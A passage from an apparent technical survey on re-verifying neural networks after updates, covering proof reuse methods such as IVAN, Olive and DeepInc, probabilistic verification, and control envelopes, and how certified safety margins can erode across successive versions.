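| Exact value | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |

Suppose these separate networks were successive versions of one network. After a minute the intervals overlap, so the developer cannot tell whether the rate has risen. After an hour they no longer overlap, which proves that it has.

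More inputs make the intervals much wider. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, sample the network first and use each output's distance from the safety boundary to decide where to split. On nine ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, their intervals for the probability of a safe output were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide. A basic branch-and-bound method had not finished any of the nine after two hours. On rocket-landing networks, which have nine inputs, the intervals were 8 to 65 points wide.

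A developer who only wants to enforce a cap doesn't need the exact share. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a quantitative property as a set of inputs, a set of allowed outputs and a minimum proportion of the inputs that must lead to allowed outputs. It also gives a sound and complete algorithm for verifying such properties. In the example above, the property could be that at least 85% of inputs give an output below 7. Version A satisfies it with 87.5%, but version B has only 8.75% and fails. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, which the earlier program could not handle.

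Other methods accept a small error in exchange for speed. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses random decision trees to propose boxes of inputs that seem to satisfy a property, then tests each box with fresh random samples. If less than 99.5% of a box satisfied the property, the chance that 1,379 samples would all pass is below 0.1%, so a box that passes very probably satisfies the property almost entirely. On the paper's hardest control task, this method covered 90% of the target region in 66 seconds with an error of 0.3%, while the proof-based PREMAP covered 79% in 656 seconds with no error.

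Plain random sampling, though, may be the best way to track the share from version to version. In their work on enumerating safe regions, Marzari and colleagues ran a million random inputs through one ACAS Xu network in 0.6 seconds and estimated that 99.25% of the region satisfied property 2. The standard error of such an estimate is about 0.01 percentage points, far smaller than the width of any proved interval above. A few dozen samples would be enough to detect a rise from 12.5% to 91%, but sampling can miss the single worst input, so it doesn't replace checking the specification.

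These shares also depend on how likely each input is. Counting by volume treats every part of the region as equally likely, but real inputs may cluster in one part of it. Several newer methods, including those of Li and colleagues and Björklund and colleagues, accept other distributions. The developer has to use the same distribution for every version, or the share could change when the network has not.

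### When only the certified bound has fallen

The rules so far assume that the developer knows each margin, but a verifier gives only a certified lower bound on it. That bound can fall because the margin has fallen or because the proof has become looser. The proof can become looser even with the same verifier and settings, because the new weights may leave more ReLUs that the verifier has to approximate.

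To tell the two causes apart, the developer also needs an upper limit on the margin, and any actual input provides one. If an attack, meaning a search for bad inputs, finds an input whose output is 4.6 units from the edge, the margin is at most 4.6. Each version's margin then lies between its certified bound and the closest approach that the attack found. Suppose the results for versions 3 and 4 of the running example are:

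- version 3: certified bound 5.5, closest approach found 6.2 (true margin 6);
- version 4: certified bound 3, closest approach found 4.6 (true margin 4.5).

The bound has dropped by 2.5, but the intervals place the true fall anywhere from 5.5 − 4.6 = 0.9 to 6.2 − 3 = 3.2, so it may or may not exceed the step limit of 2. There was certainly some fall, because the attack on version 4 found an input closer to the edge than any input to version 3 can be.

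More computation can settle whether the update meets the step limit. Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds from CROWN, a widely used method, converge on the true output as the verifier splits the input region into ever smaller pieces, so the certified bound approaches the margin. If further splitting raises version 4's bound from 3 to 4.3, the margin has fallen by at most 6.2 − 4.3 = 1.9, and the update meets the limit. If the bound stays near 3 however long the verifier runs, the developer has reason to suspect that the attack missed a worse input.

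In other cases the old version's interval is too wide. If the certified bound for version 3 had been only 4, the attack on version 4 would not have proved any fall, and the developer would have to run the verifier on version 3 again, which requires the old weights as well as the old result.

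## Conditions under which an old proof covers a new version

A developer who has kept the old proof as well as the old weights can often avoid a full verification of the new version. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, work out when this is possible. They start from a network f for which a verifier has proved that every input in a set D_in leads to an output in an allowed set D_out. The developer then tunes f into f′ and may also add a set of new inputs, Δ_in, for instance because a car has met road scenes that its designers didn't expect. The task is to show that f′ sends every input in D_in and Δ_in into D_out. (Adding inputs changes the specification, so it isn't part of migration, but it shows most simply how reuse works.)

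The old proof can leave behind three kinds of reusable material:

- **Layer sets** S₁ to Sₙ, one for each of the n layers. The first layer sends every input in D_in into S₁, each later layer sends every point of one set into the next, and Sₙ lies inside D_out. Pham and Sun's certificate for ACAS Xu, with its range for every neuron, is of this kind.
- **An abstract network** f̂, which is simpler than f and whose outputs on D_in include all the outputs of f on D_in. If f̂ satisfies the property, so does f.
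- **A Lipschitz constant** ℓ, which limits how fast the output can change: |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ ℓ|x₁ − x₂| for any two inputs.

Cheng and Yan derive six conditions for reusing this material. Each is sufficient but not necessary, so a version that fails one may still satisfy the specification.

### New inputs to an unchanged network

Their Proposition 1 uses the layer sets. Let gᵢ be the function that layer i computes. If g₂(g₁(x)) is in S₂ for every old and new input x, the property holds for all these inputs, because the old proof already covers everything from S₂ onwards. The developer therefore has to analyse only the first two layers.

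In Cheng and Yan's example, two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the stored range for one neuron in the second layer is 0 to 12. The developer raises the upper limit on both inputs to 1.1. The range arithmetic that produced the 12 now gives 12.4, which is outside the stored range. But an exact calculation shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the old proof still applies. The arithmetic overshoots for the same reason as in the small example in the first section.

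Reuse worked here partly because the old proof was loose. The neuron's true maximum on the original inputs was 6, so a tight stored range of 0 to 6 would have excluded 6.2.

Proposition 3 uses the Lipschitz constant. Let κ be an upper limit on the distance from any new input to the nearest old one. The output at a new input is then within ℓκ of an old output, and Sₙ contains all the old outputs. The property therefore holds if every point within ℓκ of Sₙ is allowed. Cheng and Yan illustrate this with allowed outputs of [−10, 10] and a proved range of [1, 8]:

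- The old inputs fill a square from 1 to 2 in each direction, and the new square runs from 0.99 to 2.01.
- The new corners are about 0.014 from the old square, which Cheng and Yan round up to κ = 0.02.
- With ℓ = 100, the output can change by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2.
- The new range is [1 − 2, 8 + 2] = [−1, 10], which is inside [−10, 10].

The check passes, but the certified bound has fallen from 2 to 0, so this method cannot certify any larger κ.

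The bound has loosened, but the network is the same, and its outputs on the new inputs may all lie between 1 and 8. Rounding κ up accounts for some of the loosening, since the unrounded distance would give an upper limit of about 9.4. A new verifier run on the larger square might remove the rest. A developer who applied a cross-version requirement to these certified bounds could therefore block an update even though the network's actual margin had not fallen.

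### New weights

The Lipschitz constant in Proposition 3 belongs to the old network, and new weights can change it. For a tuned network f′ with layers g′₁ to g′ₙ, Proposition 4 goes back to the layer sets and requires that:

- g′₁(x) is in S₁ for every specified input x;
- g′ᵢ₊₁(x) is in Sᵢ₊₁ for every x in Sᵢ, for each i from 1 to n − 2;
- g′ₙ(x) is in D_out for every x in Sₙ₋₁.

This is enough because the new network's first layer puts an input in S₁, the second moves it to S₂, and so on up to Sₙ₋₁, from which the last layer can only reach allowed outputs.

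Each check involves a single layer, and all the checks can run at the same time. For an ACAS Xu network, the developer would solve a series of problems with at most 50 ReLUs each instead of one problem with 300, which can greatly reduce the worst-case time because it grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. However, each check must hold for every point in a stored set, including points that no real input produces, so a version that meets the specification can fail because of those points alone.

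After a failure, the developer can keep only some of the stored sets and check several layers together, which is more precise but slower. If just one set is too small, Cheng and Yan suggest enlarging it and recomputing the sets that follow until one fits inside an old set. In the worst case, the problem starts in the first layer and the developer has to verify the whole network again.

Proposition 6 lets the developer reuse the abstract network. If the outputs of f̂ on D_in also include all the outputs of f′, then f′ satisfies the property too. The developer still has to establish this inclusion for the new weights, but doesn't have to prove anything further about f̂. Keeping the same f̂ also limits migration, because no version's margin can be smaller than the margin of f̂.

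### Where the last layer may land

Proposition 4 doesn't limit migration in this way, because it keeps the old version's inner sets but lets the last layer's output fall anywhere in D_out, not just in the old output range Sₙ. Suppose the last hidden value ranges over [1, 8], the last layer multiplies it by 1, and the allowed outputs are [−10, 10] as before. An update that raises this weight to 1.25 satisfies all the conditions, although the largest output rises from 8 to 10 and the margin falls from 2 to zero.

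A developer could instead require every new version to land in Sₙ. Every version would then have a margin of at least 2, the bound certified for version 0. If version 0's true margin was larger, later versions could still lose the excess. But this is restrictive, since in this example only a weight of exactly 1 keeps the output within [1, 8]. Storing a wider range of [0, 9] would allow any weight from 0 to 1.125 but lower the guaranteed margin to 1.

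It also matters whether the developer replaces the stored range after each update. Suppose each version must stay within the previous version's proved range, widened by 1 on both sides to leave room for learning. Version 1 can then reach 9, and version 2 can reach 10.

| The last layer must land in | Stored range after an update | Certified bound, starting from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The allowed set [−10, 10] | not used | can fall to 0 in one update |
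| Version 0's range [1, 8] | kept | never below 2 |
| Version 0's range widened to [0, 9] | kept | never below 1 |
| The previous version's range widened by 1 | replaced | can fall to 0 in two updates |

The last row is a step limit and has the weakness described in the previous section. If the range could be replaced but not widened, each range would have to fit inside the one before, so the certified bound could never fall. Some retraining methods described in a later section relax the certificate during training, so they involve the same choice of reference version.

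### A test on a small car

Cheng and Yan tested their approach on a one-tenth-scale car that steers by camera. Its network turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into one number, which sets the next point to drive towards. Because verifiers could not handle the whole network, they verified only the layers after the convolutions and kept the convolutional weights fixed. The specified inputs were therefore ranges of neuron values inside the network, not images. They recorded these ranges on their data, added a buffer, and enlarged the ranges whenever the moving car produced values outside them.

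The safety property held for four more networks, each tuned from the one before. Re-verification took between 4.19% and 37.52% of the original time after weight changes, and between 0.16% and 5.27% after input enlargement. The 37.52% comes from a case in which the original verification was already fast.

The figures for weight changes somewhat understate the verification time, because Cheng and Yan split the network into two parts, checked them separately and counted only the slower check. Without parallel hardware, the total could be up to twice as large. Reuse saved time over the short series they tested, but they give no output ranges for the successive networks, so it is unclear whether the margin fell.

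### Allowing for a range of weights

Some networks change while they are in use, such as one that predicts a person's movements and adapts to that person. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, try to verify such networks after every update. They use a verifier that splits the input region into pieces, which they call branches, and they save time in three ways:

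- They reuse the old branches. Finding a good way to split the region takes most of the time, and a small update rarely calls for a different split.
- They build an interval network, in which each weight is a range instead of a number. If a weight of −2 becomes the range from −2.1 to −1.9, a proof for the interval network covers every version whose weight stays in that range. The developer only has to confirm that the new weights are inside their ranges.
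- When an update changes only the last layer, they store the set of values that reach it and recompute just that layer.

Wei and Liu tested this on a motion-prediction network with 100 neurons per hidden layer, across 100 successive time steps, and on an image classifier. The table gives the average verification time.

| Method | Motion, all layers updated | Motion, last layer updated | Image classifier |
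|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 11.55 s | 11.40 s | 74.8 s |
| Reused branches | 3.90 s | 3.94 s | 24.3 s |
| Reused branches and interval network | 0.43 s | 0.38 s | 7.8 s |
| All three methods | – | 0.12 s | – |

These times are for incomplete proofs. On the motion task, even the check from scratch verified only about 94% of the input region, as estimated by sampling. The faster methods verified slightly less (93.1% with the interval network). The interval network gives looser bounds because it has to cover many versions at once, and wider weight ranges loosen them further. Wei and Liu chose a range five times the largest weight change in a single update.

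When a weight leaves its range, Wei and Liu build a new interval network around the current weights. The current version becomes the reference version, so a long series of small updates can move the weights any distance. Keeping the original ranges would prevent that but would block further learning once a weight reached the end of its range. A later section covers methods that use optimisation to find large certified sets of weights, which let training change the weights more before they reach a limit.

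### Wider sets are easier to reuse

A developer can also prepare the old proof for reuse by widening its layer sets. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) does this for quantized and pruned networks with a tool called FANC. FANC takes a box of values at an intermediate layer of the original network and expands it until the property would fail at the output. It then adjusts the box to suit each new version. If the new version's values at that layer fall inside the adjusted box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

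On quantized networks, FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as the same verifier without reuse, with a median of 1.55. On pruned networks, the median was 1.48. FANC proves as many properties as the ordinary verifier. But widening a box as far as the property permits uses up the slack in the original proof, so when a new version falls inside the box, the developer learns only that its margin is not negative. To track the margin, the developer has to expand the box against a stricter limit or calculate the new version's output range separately.

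Reuse can also waste time. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the saving. If a network has L equally slow layers and a share ρ of checks fall inside a stored set at layer k, reuse saves a fraction ρ(L − k)/L of the work, minus the time spent building and searching the stored sets. Matches are more common in later layers, but a match there skips less work. With seven layers, and before subtracting that time, an 80% match rate at layer 2 saves 57% of the work, while a 100% match rate at layer 6 saves only 14%.

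In experiments by Das and colleagues, an existing method that always used the same two layers slowed verification by up to 14% when matches were rare. Their own tool first tests 200 sample checks and turns reuse off if it won't help, which reduced the average slowdown in such cases from 10.1% to 1.6%. They ran many different checks on a single network rather than the same check on successive versions, so their match rates don't apply to retraining. The trade-off between match rate and remaining layers still applies, because it depends only on how much of the network the verifier can skip.

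### Proving the physical system safe once

These methods concern only a network's inputs and outputs. To prove that the whole physical system stays safe, a developer also needs a world model like the one mentioned in the first section, and the proof has to hold however long the system runs. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) separate the part of the proof about the physical system from the network, so that this part remains valid after every update.

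Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine a controller's decisions with continuous motion. Engineers use it to write a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are allowed in each state. *CESAR* (2023) generates such rules automatically. In one of its examples, a train may always brake but may accelerate only when it is far enough from the end of its track.

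A deliberately simplified car from Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, shows how the proof works. The car is at position p, which must stay above zero, and its controller sets the velocity v at least every T seconds. The control envelope allows any v for which p + Tv > 0:

- If p > 0 and the controller obeys the rule, the car's position until the next decision lies between p and p + Tv, so it stays above zero.
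- The next decision therefore also starts from a position above zero, and the same argument applies again.
- By induction, the car is safe for an unlimited time.

This proof doesn't mention any network. To show that a particular network is safe, the developer only has to verify that for every p > 0 it outputs a v with p + Tv > 0. Teuber and colleagues prove more generally that if a network's actions stay within the control envelope in every state that the safety proof covers, the network inherits the guarantee of safety for unlimited time. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, describes the same approach. After retraining, the developer repeats only the check on the network.

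That check is still demanding. Teuber and colleagues applied it to eight collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 270 ReLUs, the largest they had verified. For encounters with an aircraft in level flight, they proved two networks safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and listing all their unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. The two networks proved safe for level flight still had counterexamples when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

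Prebet and colleagues checked two successive highway-driving controllers in the same way. The first had 14,917 regions of unsafe behaviour. They trained a second, smaller network with more emergency braking in its simulated traffic, and it had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes. The two region counts are not comparable, because the second check covered more cars and made different assumptions about braking.

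The control envelope can also protect a system whose network fails the check. While the car is driving, a monitor compares each action with the envelope and replaces forbidden actions with safe ones. In runs where the car in front braked hard, the controlled car crashed in 99.6% of runs with the first network alone and in none with the monitor. The monitor needs no new proof when the network changes, but it requires a safe fallback action in every situation.

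Control envelopes do not stop migration. Prebet and colleagues recommend making them as wide as safety permits, so that one proof covers as many controllers as possible. In the simplified car, let T be one second and suppose three successive versions set v to −0.5p, −0.9p and −0.99p. All three pass. If the car starts 10 metres from zero, after one second it is 5, 1 and 0.1 metres away under the three versions respectively. If the controller takes 1.05 seconds to react, the first two versions are still safe at that point, but the third has overshot by about 0.4 metres.

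The margin would not reveal this. The specification includes positions arbitrarily close to zero, where p + Tv is also close to zero, so all three versions have a margin of zero. The developer would have to compare the versions at the same position.

The guarantee also depends on how well the proof's model of the system matches the real system. In the highway simulator's default settings, the "brake" action could make the car accelerate, so Prebet and colleagues had to train new networks with different settings. Rounding is another source of error, because the original proofs assume exact arithmetic. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) account for limited errors in sensing, computation and carrying out commands within the safety proof. Like the built-in buffer discussed earlier, this protects only against errors up to the assumed size.

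## Benchmarks of verifiers that reuse an earlier search

Stored layer sets save some of the work of computing bounds, but verifiers spend most of their time on the cases that splitting creates (up to 99.4% in Wei and Liu's experiments). IVAN, a tool by Ugare and colleagues, reuses the splits by starting its check of a new version with the cases that settled the old one.

Three of the four researchers who built IVAN had built FANC, the tool from the previous section, a year earlier. FANC works only with incomplete verifiers and a few kinds of specification, such as changes to one patch of an image. IVAN is complete and can extend any branch-and-bound verifier.

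### From nine calls to three

The splits of a branch-and-bound search form a tree. The root is the whole problem, each split adds two branches, and the leaves are the problems at the ends. The proof is complete when the analyser (the part of the verifier that computes bounds) has settled every leaf.

In the example with four ReLUs from the first section, the finished tree has nine nodes. The analyser failed on four, which the verifier then split, and settled the other five, which are the leaves. A fresh search on a slightly altered version builds the same tree, so it also takes nine analyser calls.

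IVAN can start from the five old leaves instead. It skips the other four problems because the analyser failed on them last time and will probably fail again. In the example, all five leaves pass, so the proof takes five calls. If the new version needs the same tree, skipping these problems alone can't quite halve the number of calls, because a tree of two-way splits always has one more leaf than it has splits.

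To save more, IVAN looks for a smaller tree. It scores each old split by how much the split raised the bound. Suppose a problem had a bound of −7 and its two halves had bounds of −6 and −2. The bound rose by 1 in one half and by 5 in the other, and the score is the smaller figure, 1, since the verifier has to settle both halves. IVAN averages the scores of each ReLU over all the places where the verifier split it, and ranks the ReLUs for the new search by

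α × (the verifier's usual estimate) + (1 − α) × (average score − θ).

Here α is the weight given to the usual estimate, and θ is the score below which past experience counts against a ReLU. A search that starts from the root with this new ranking also takes five calls in the example.

Pruning lets IVAN combine both ideas. IVAN deletes old splits with poor scores. For each deleted split, it moves the branches of one half up to the parent problem, choosing the half whose bound was closer to the parent's. In the example, the first split is a poor one. Deleting it leaves a tree with three leaves, and the new version passes on all three.

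| Method | Calls to the analyser | New splits |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh search | 9 | 4 |
| Old leaves | 5 | 0 |
| New ranking, from the root | 5 | 2 |
| Pruned tree and new ranking | 3 | 0 |

### Why the answer can still be trusted

IVAN can safely delete half of an old proof and build on the rest because the tree contains only a list of cases, such as "ReLU 4 is on and ReLU 3 is off". IVAN discards the old bounds and computes new ones from the new weights for every leaf.

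The input to a ReLU is either negative or it isn't, so the two halves of a split always cover the whole problem being split. Ugare and colleagues prove by induction that the leaves of any tree of such splits together cover the original problem, whichever network the tree came from. If the analyser is sound and proves the property on every leaf, the property holds for the new version.

If a leaf fails, IVAN splits it further. It never splits the same ReLU twice along one branch, so the search ends at the latest when every ReLU has a fixed setting, which makes the network linear and the analyser's bounds exact. IVAN is therefore as complete as the verifier it extends, and an unsuitable tree can slow the search but can't produce a false proof. The new version needs the same layout as the old one, or the ReLUs named in the tree might not exist.

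### How much change the old tree tolerates

Ugare and colleagues also work out when the old tree is certain to be enough without any new splits. Their Theorem 4 covers updates that change only the weights of the last layer, as some fine-tuning does. If the old tree proved the property, it also proves it for the new version whenever

δ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ · η).

- δ is the size of the update: the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the last layer's weights.
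- LB is the lowest value that the old tree leaves possible for the score that the specification requires to be at least zero. For a proved property, it is the certified bound.
- C is the list of coefficients that turns the network's outputs into that score, and ‖C‖ is its length. If one output must exceed another, the coefficients are 1 and −1 and the length is √2.
- η is the greatest length of the list of values entering the last layer, as far as the analyser can tell.

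An update of size δ changes the outputs by at most δη, and so changes the score by at most ‖C‖δη. If ‖C‖δη is no more than the certified bound, the score can't fall below zero.

With ‖C‖ = 1 and η = 20, a certified bound of 10 allows an update of 10/20 = 0.5, and a bound of 0.4 allows an update of 0.4/20 = 0.02. These bounds match the margins of versions 0 and 8 in the invented series, so the largest update the guarantee covers is 25 times smaller at version 8 than at version 0.

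Under the theorem, a long series of updates can also bring the certified bound close to zero without any version failing. Let b be the current certified bound, and let each update have size b/(2‖C‖η), half the theorem's limit. The score then falls by at most b/2, so the new bound is at least b/2 and the version passes. Since the earlier layers have not changed, η stays the same, and the next update can be sized the same way from the new bound. After n updates, the theorem guarantees only a bound of b/2ⁿ, which is still above zero.

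A network can lose this much in practice. Suppose the last layer multiplies a value between 0 and 20 by a weight w, and the output must not exceed 15. The margin is then 15 − 20w.

| Version | Weight w | Size of update | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.6875 | 0.0625 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.71875 | 0.03125 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.734375 | 0.015625 | 0.3125 |

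After five updates, 97% of the margin has gone, and the old tree has sufficed every time.

In this series, w never moves more than 0.5 from its value in version 0, so the developer can use the same inequality as a cross-version requirement by always measuring δ from version 0. Keeping that distance to at most 0.25 guarantees a margin of at least 5 in this example, and the developer can check it with a subtraction instead of a verifier run. This limit would stop the series at version 2.

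The guarantee doesn't cover updates that change earlier layers, as most quantization, pruning and retraining do. The evidence that old trees remain useful for these updates comes from experiments.

### What IVAN saved

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on quantized networks, whose weights they had rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. Five were image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons, trained on either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). The specifications were local robustness properties. The table shows how many times faster IVAN's checks were than a fresh search, measured by total time.

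| Classifier | Old leaves only, 16-bit | Old leaves only, 8-bit | Full IVAN, 16-bit | Full IVAN, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.51 | 1.07 | 4.43 | 2.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.62 | 1.27 | 3.09 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10, basic | 1.02 | 1.08 | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.43 | 0.75 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.64 | 1.15 | 3.21 | 1.25 |

The reported speedup across all the image classifiers had a geometric mean of 2.4. On ACAS Xu, where the verifier splits ranges of inputs instead of ReLUs, the mean was 3.8. Measured by total time, the ACAS Xu checks were 9.5 times as fast with 16-bit weights and 3.1 times as fast with 8-bit weights.

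IVAN did worse with 8-bit weights on every network. Rounding to 8 bits moves the weights further, so the old tree is less useful. Most of the benefit came from improving the tree. Restarting from the old leaves without improving the tree saved little time with 8-bit weights and slowed verification of one network.

IVAN saved far more time on hard queries than on easy ones, which the averages don't show. On the fully connected MNIST network with 16-bit weights, 86 of the 100 queries had trees of at most five nodes. Together these took 19.1 seconds from scratch and 18.1 seconds with IVAN, and some ran slightly slower with IVAN because storing the tree took time. Twelve harder queries took 160.4 seconds from scratch and 22.8 with IVAN. Neither method settled the other two. The largest speedup in the study was on one of the hard queries, which went from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, or 43 times as fast.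 Pruning had cut its tree from 345 nodes to 28, of which only 14 needed a call.

The speedup also depends on the settings. On the same network, re-ranking gave no speedup with θ set to zero, although the full method was still about 2.5 times as fast as a fresh search.

Ugare and colleagues then changed every weight at random to find the point at which reuse stops helping. With changes of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as a fresh search. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of the five networks, taking about 1.75 times as long in the worst case. They consider even the 2% test harsher than ordinary quantization, pruning or fine-tuning.

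### Looking for failures first

If a new version breaks the specification, the verifier can stop at the first real counterexample, so the order in which it checks the leaves affects how soon it finishes. IVAN checks them in no particular order. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool that starts with the leaves most likely to contain a counterexample.

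Olive chooses which leaves of the old tree to explore by their depth and their bound. A deep leaf involves less approximation, so a counterexample found there is more likely to be real. A leaf with a low bound was closer to violating the specification. One variant of Olive always takes the deepest leaf and uses the bound to break ties. The other divides its effort between promising leaves and those it has explored less.

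Zhang and colleagues tested IVAN and Olive on 1,445 robustness problems, using 15 networks they made by pruning or quantizing five originals. They sized each input region so that the original search would produce a large tree, usually of 100 to 500 nodes, which excluded the easy queries that made up most of IVAN's own tests. IVAN was 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as ordinary branch and bound, and Olive was faster than IVAN on 14 of the 15 networks. Olive's best average was about 35 times as fast as ordinary branch and bound, on an MNIST network with 12% of its weights pruned.

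Almost all of Olive's advantage came from versions that failed. When the property held, Olive took about as long as IVAN, because a proof has to cover every leaf regardless of the order in which the verifier visits them.

After heavier pruning, reuse was sometimes far slower than a fresh search. On the basic CIFAR-10 network, IVAN was 1.69 times as fast as a fresh search after 3% pruning, but it took about 14 times as long after 7% pruning and 50 times as long after 12%. Olive did no better. Yet both tools saved time on MNIST networks with 7% and 12% pruning, so the share of weights removed doesn't reliably predict whether an old tree will help. Zhang and colleagues leave how to measure similarity between versions to future work. In the meantime, a developer could run a fresh search alongside the reused one and stop when either finishes, which would limit the total computation to about double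 that of the faster search.

These speedups also depend on what the tools were compared with. Ugare and colleagues extended verifiers published between 2017 and 2021. Zhang and colleagues included α,β-CROWN, the recent competition winner, and found that it performed about as well as ordinary branch and bound on most of the networks. But they ran it on a machine with 60 virtual processor cores, and α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors, so the comparison may understate its performance. It remains uncertain how much time the fastest current verifiers would save by reusing an old search tree.

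### Rechecking old contradictions

A different approach reuses the reasons the old branches failed. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to Reluplex, the early verifier introduced with the ACAS Xu properties. Reluplex writes the network as a set of equations, adds the assumption that the output is unacceptable, and looks for values that satisfy them all. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no unacceptable output exists.

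For example, suppose one branch requires x to be at least 3, but x = 2a − b, where a is at most 1 and b is at least 0. Then x can't exceed 2, and the branch is impossible. If an update raises the coefficient of a from 2 to 2.3, x still can't exceed 2.3, so the same equation rules out the branch. If the coefficient rises to 3.2, x can reach 3.2, so the equation no longer rules out the branch and the solver has to search again.

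Yang and colleagues' solver, DeepInc, stores which equation closed each branch. For a new version of the model, it goes straight to each of those branches, rearranges the new equations into the same form, tightens the ranges of the variables and tests the key equation. If the old search ended with a counterexample, DeepInc looks for a new one in the same branch and nearby branches.

Solvers for ordinary logic problems have reused earlier work for decades, but their methods assume that each new problem adds or removes a few constraints and leaves the rest unchanged. Retraining can change nearly every constraint slightly. Ugare and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, where restarting from its earlier solution saved hardly any time.

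DeepInc was faster than a fresh search in most cases when the change to the network was not large. When the property held both before and after the change, it could be several orders of magnitude faster. In all the cases where it was slower, Yang and colleagues found signs that a small change in weights had substantially changed the network's behaviour.

DeepInc also checks whether a repair to the network worked. The repair method limits how much the weights may change, so that properties the network already satisfied are likely to still hold. This limit is a simple cross-version requirement, but by itself it does not guarantee anything about the margin.

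### Reuse between questions about one version

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse work between queries about a single, unchanged network. When their verifier finds that a combination of ReLU settings can't lead to a violation, it stores that combination as a conflict. If "ReLU 1 on and ReLU 4 off" is impossible for a large input region, it is also impossible for any smaller region inside it, so later searches of the smaller region can skip that combination.

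This argument fails for a new version of the model. It assumes that any input that violates the property in the smaller region also violates it in the larger one, with the same ReLUs on and off. New weights can turn on different ReLUs for the same input, so a stored conflict may no longer hold. IVAN avoids this problem because it reuses only the cases to check, not the conclusions about them.

Learned conflicts could still help with migration, because they reduce the computation needed to measure a version's margin. Elsaleh and colleagues tested them on the robustness radius, the largest distance an image can move before the network may change its label. This margin is measured on inputs instead of outputs. Finding the radius takes a series of queries. Each proof raises the lower limit and each counterexample reduces the upper limit, until the two are within 0.001 of each other.

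On an MNIST network, learned conflicts cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35. The number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. The largest speedup, 1.9, came from 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system, in which the verifier repeatedly split difficult input regions into smaller ones. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (December 2025), which also works within one network, stores the leaves of each search, as IVAN does, and starts the next query from them.

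### Whether rising cost signals a shrinking margin

A developer who re-verifies every version learns the running time without any extra work, and a rising time might be an early sign of migration. Theorem 4 gives some reason to expect this, because the tolerated update shrinks in proportion to the certified bound. Updates of a constant size should therefore eventually break the old proof and force the verifier to split further.

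That warning could come very late. In the invented series of nine versions, with ‖C‖ = 1 and η = 20, suppose the bounds equal the margins and every update changes the last layer by 0.1. The theorem then covers any update that starts from a bound of at least 2. This includes every update up to version 6, so the same leaves keep passing with the same number of calls. The check could first take longer at version 7, when 82% of the margin is already gone. In the series where each update uses half the remaining bound, the number of calls might never rise.

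Verification can also take longer while the margin is comfortable. A verifier stops splitting as soon as its bound reaches zero, so a version with a true margin of 10 might leave a tree whose weakest leaf has a bound of 0.1. That tree is guaranteed to remain sufficient only for updates of up to 0.005, and the next version may need many more splits even if its margin is still 10. The experiments with random changes and heavy pruning show that a large update can also increase verification time. DeepInc's slow cases suggest that the model's behaviour changed, but not necessarily that it came closer to violating the specification. A different machine or a new setting for θ would also affect the time.

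Once a version violates the specification, verification may become faster again, because the verifier can stop at the first counterexample. A sudden drop in running time is therefore not evidence that the version is safer, although in this case the verdict shows the violation.

The published experiments don't show how closely verification time follows the margin. Ugare and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both compare each original network with altered copies of it, rather than following a long chain of versions. They report times and numbers of solved queries, but no margins. Yang and colleagues pose the problem for one network and one modification of it. Wei and Liu follow a chain of 100 updates, each of which changed any layer by at most about 0.0005, so the whole chain could have moved a layer by up to 0.05. They don't report margins either, so their results don't show whether the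 margin fell along the way.

Developers could collect this evidence with little extra computation, because the tools already compute most of it. IVAN uses the bound at every node to score the splits, and Olive stores those bounds to order the leaves. The lowest bound among the leaves of a finished proof is a certified bound for that version. If the developer checks two versions with the same unpruned tree, both bounds use the same splits, so different splits can't make the bounds differ when the margin has not changed. Looser approximations still can, so a fall in the lowest bound would be a reason to measure the margin more precisely.

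## Retraining experiments that preserve certificates

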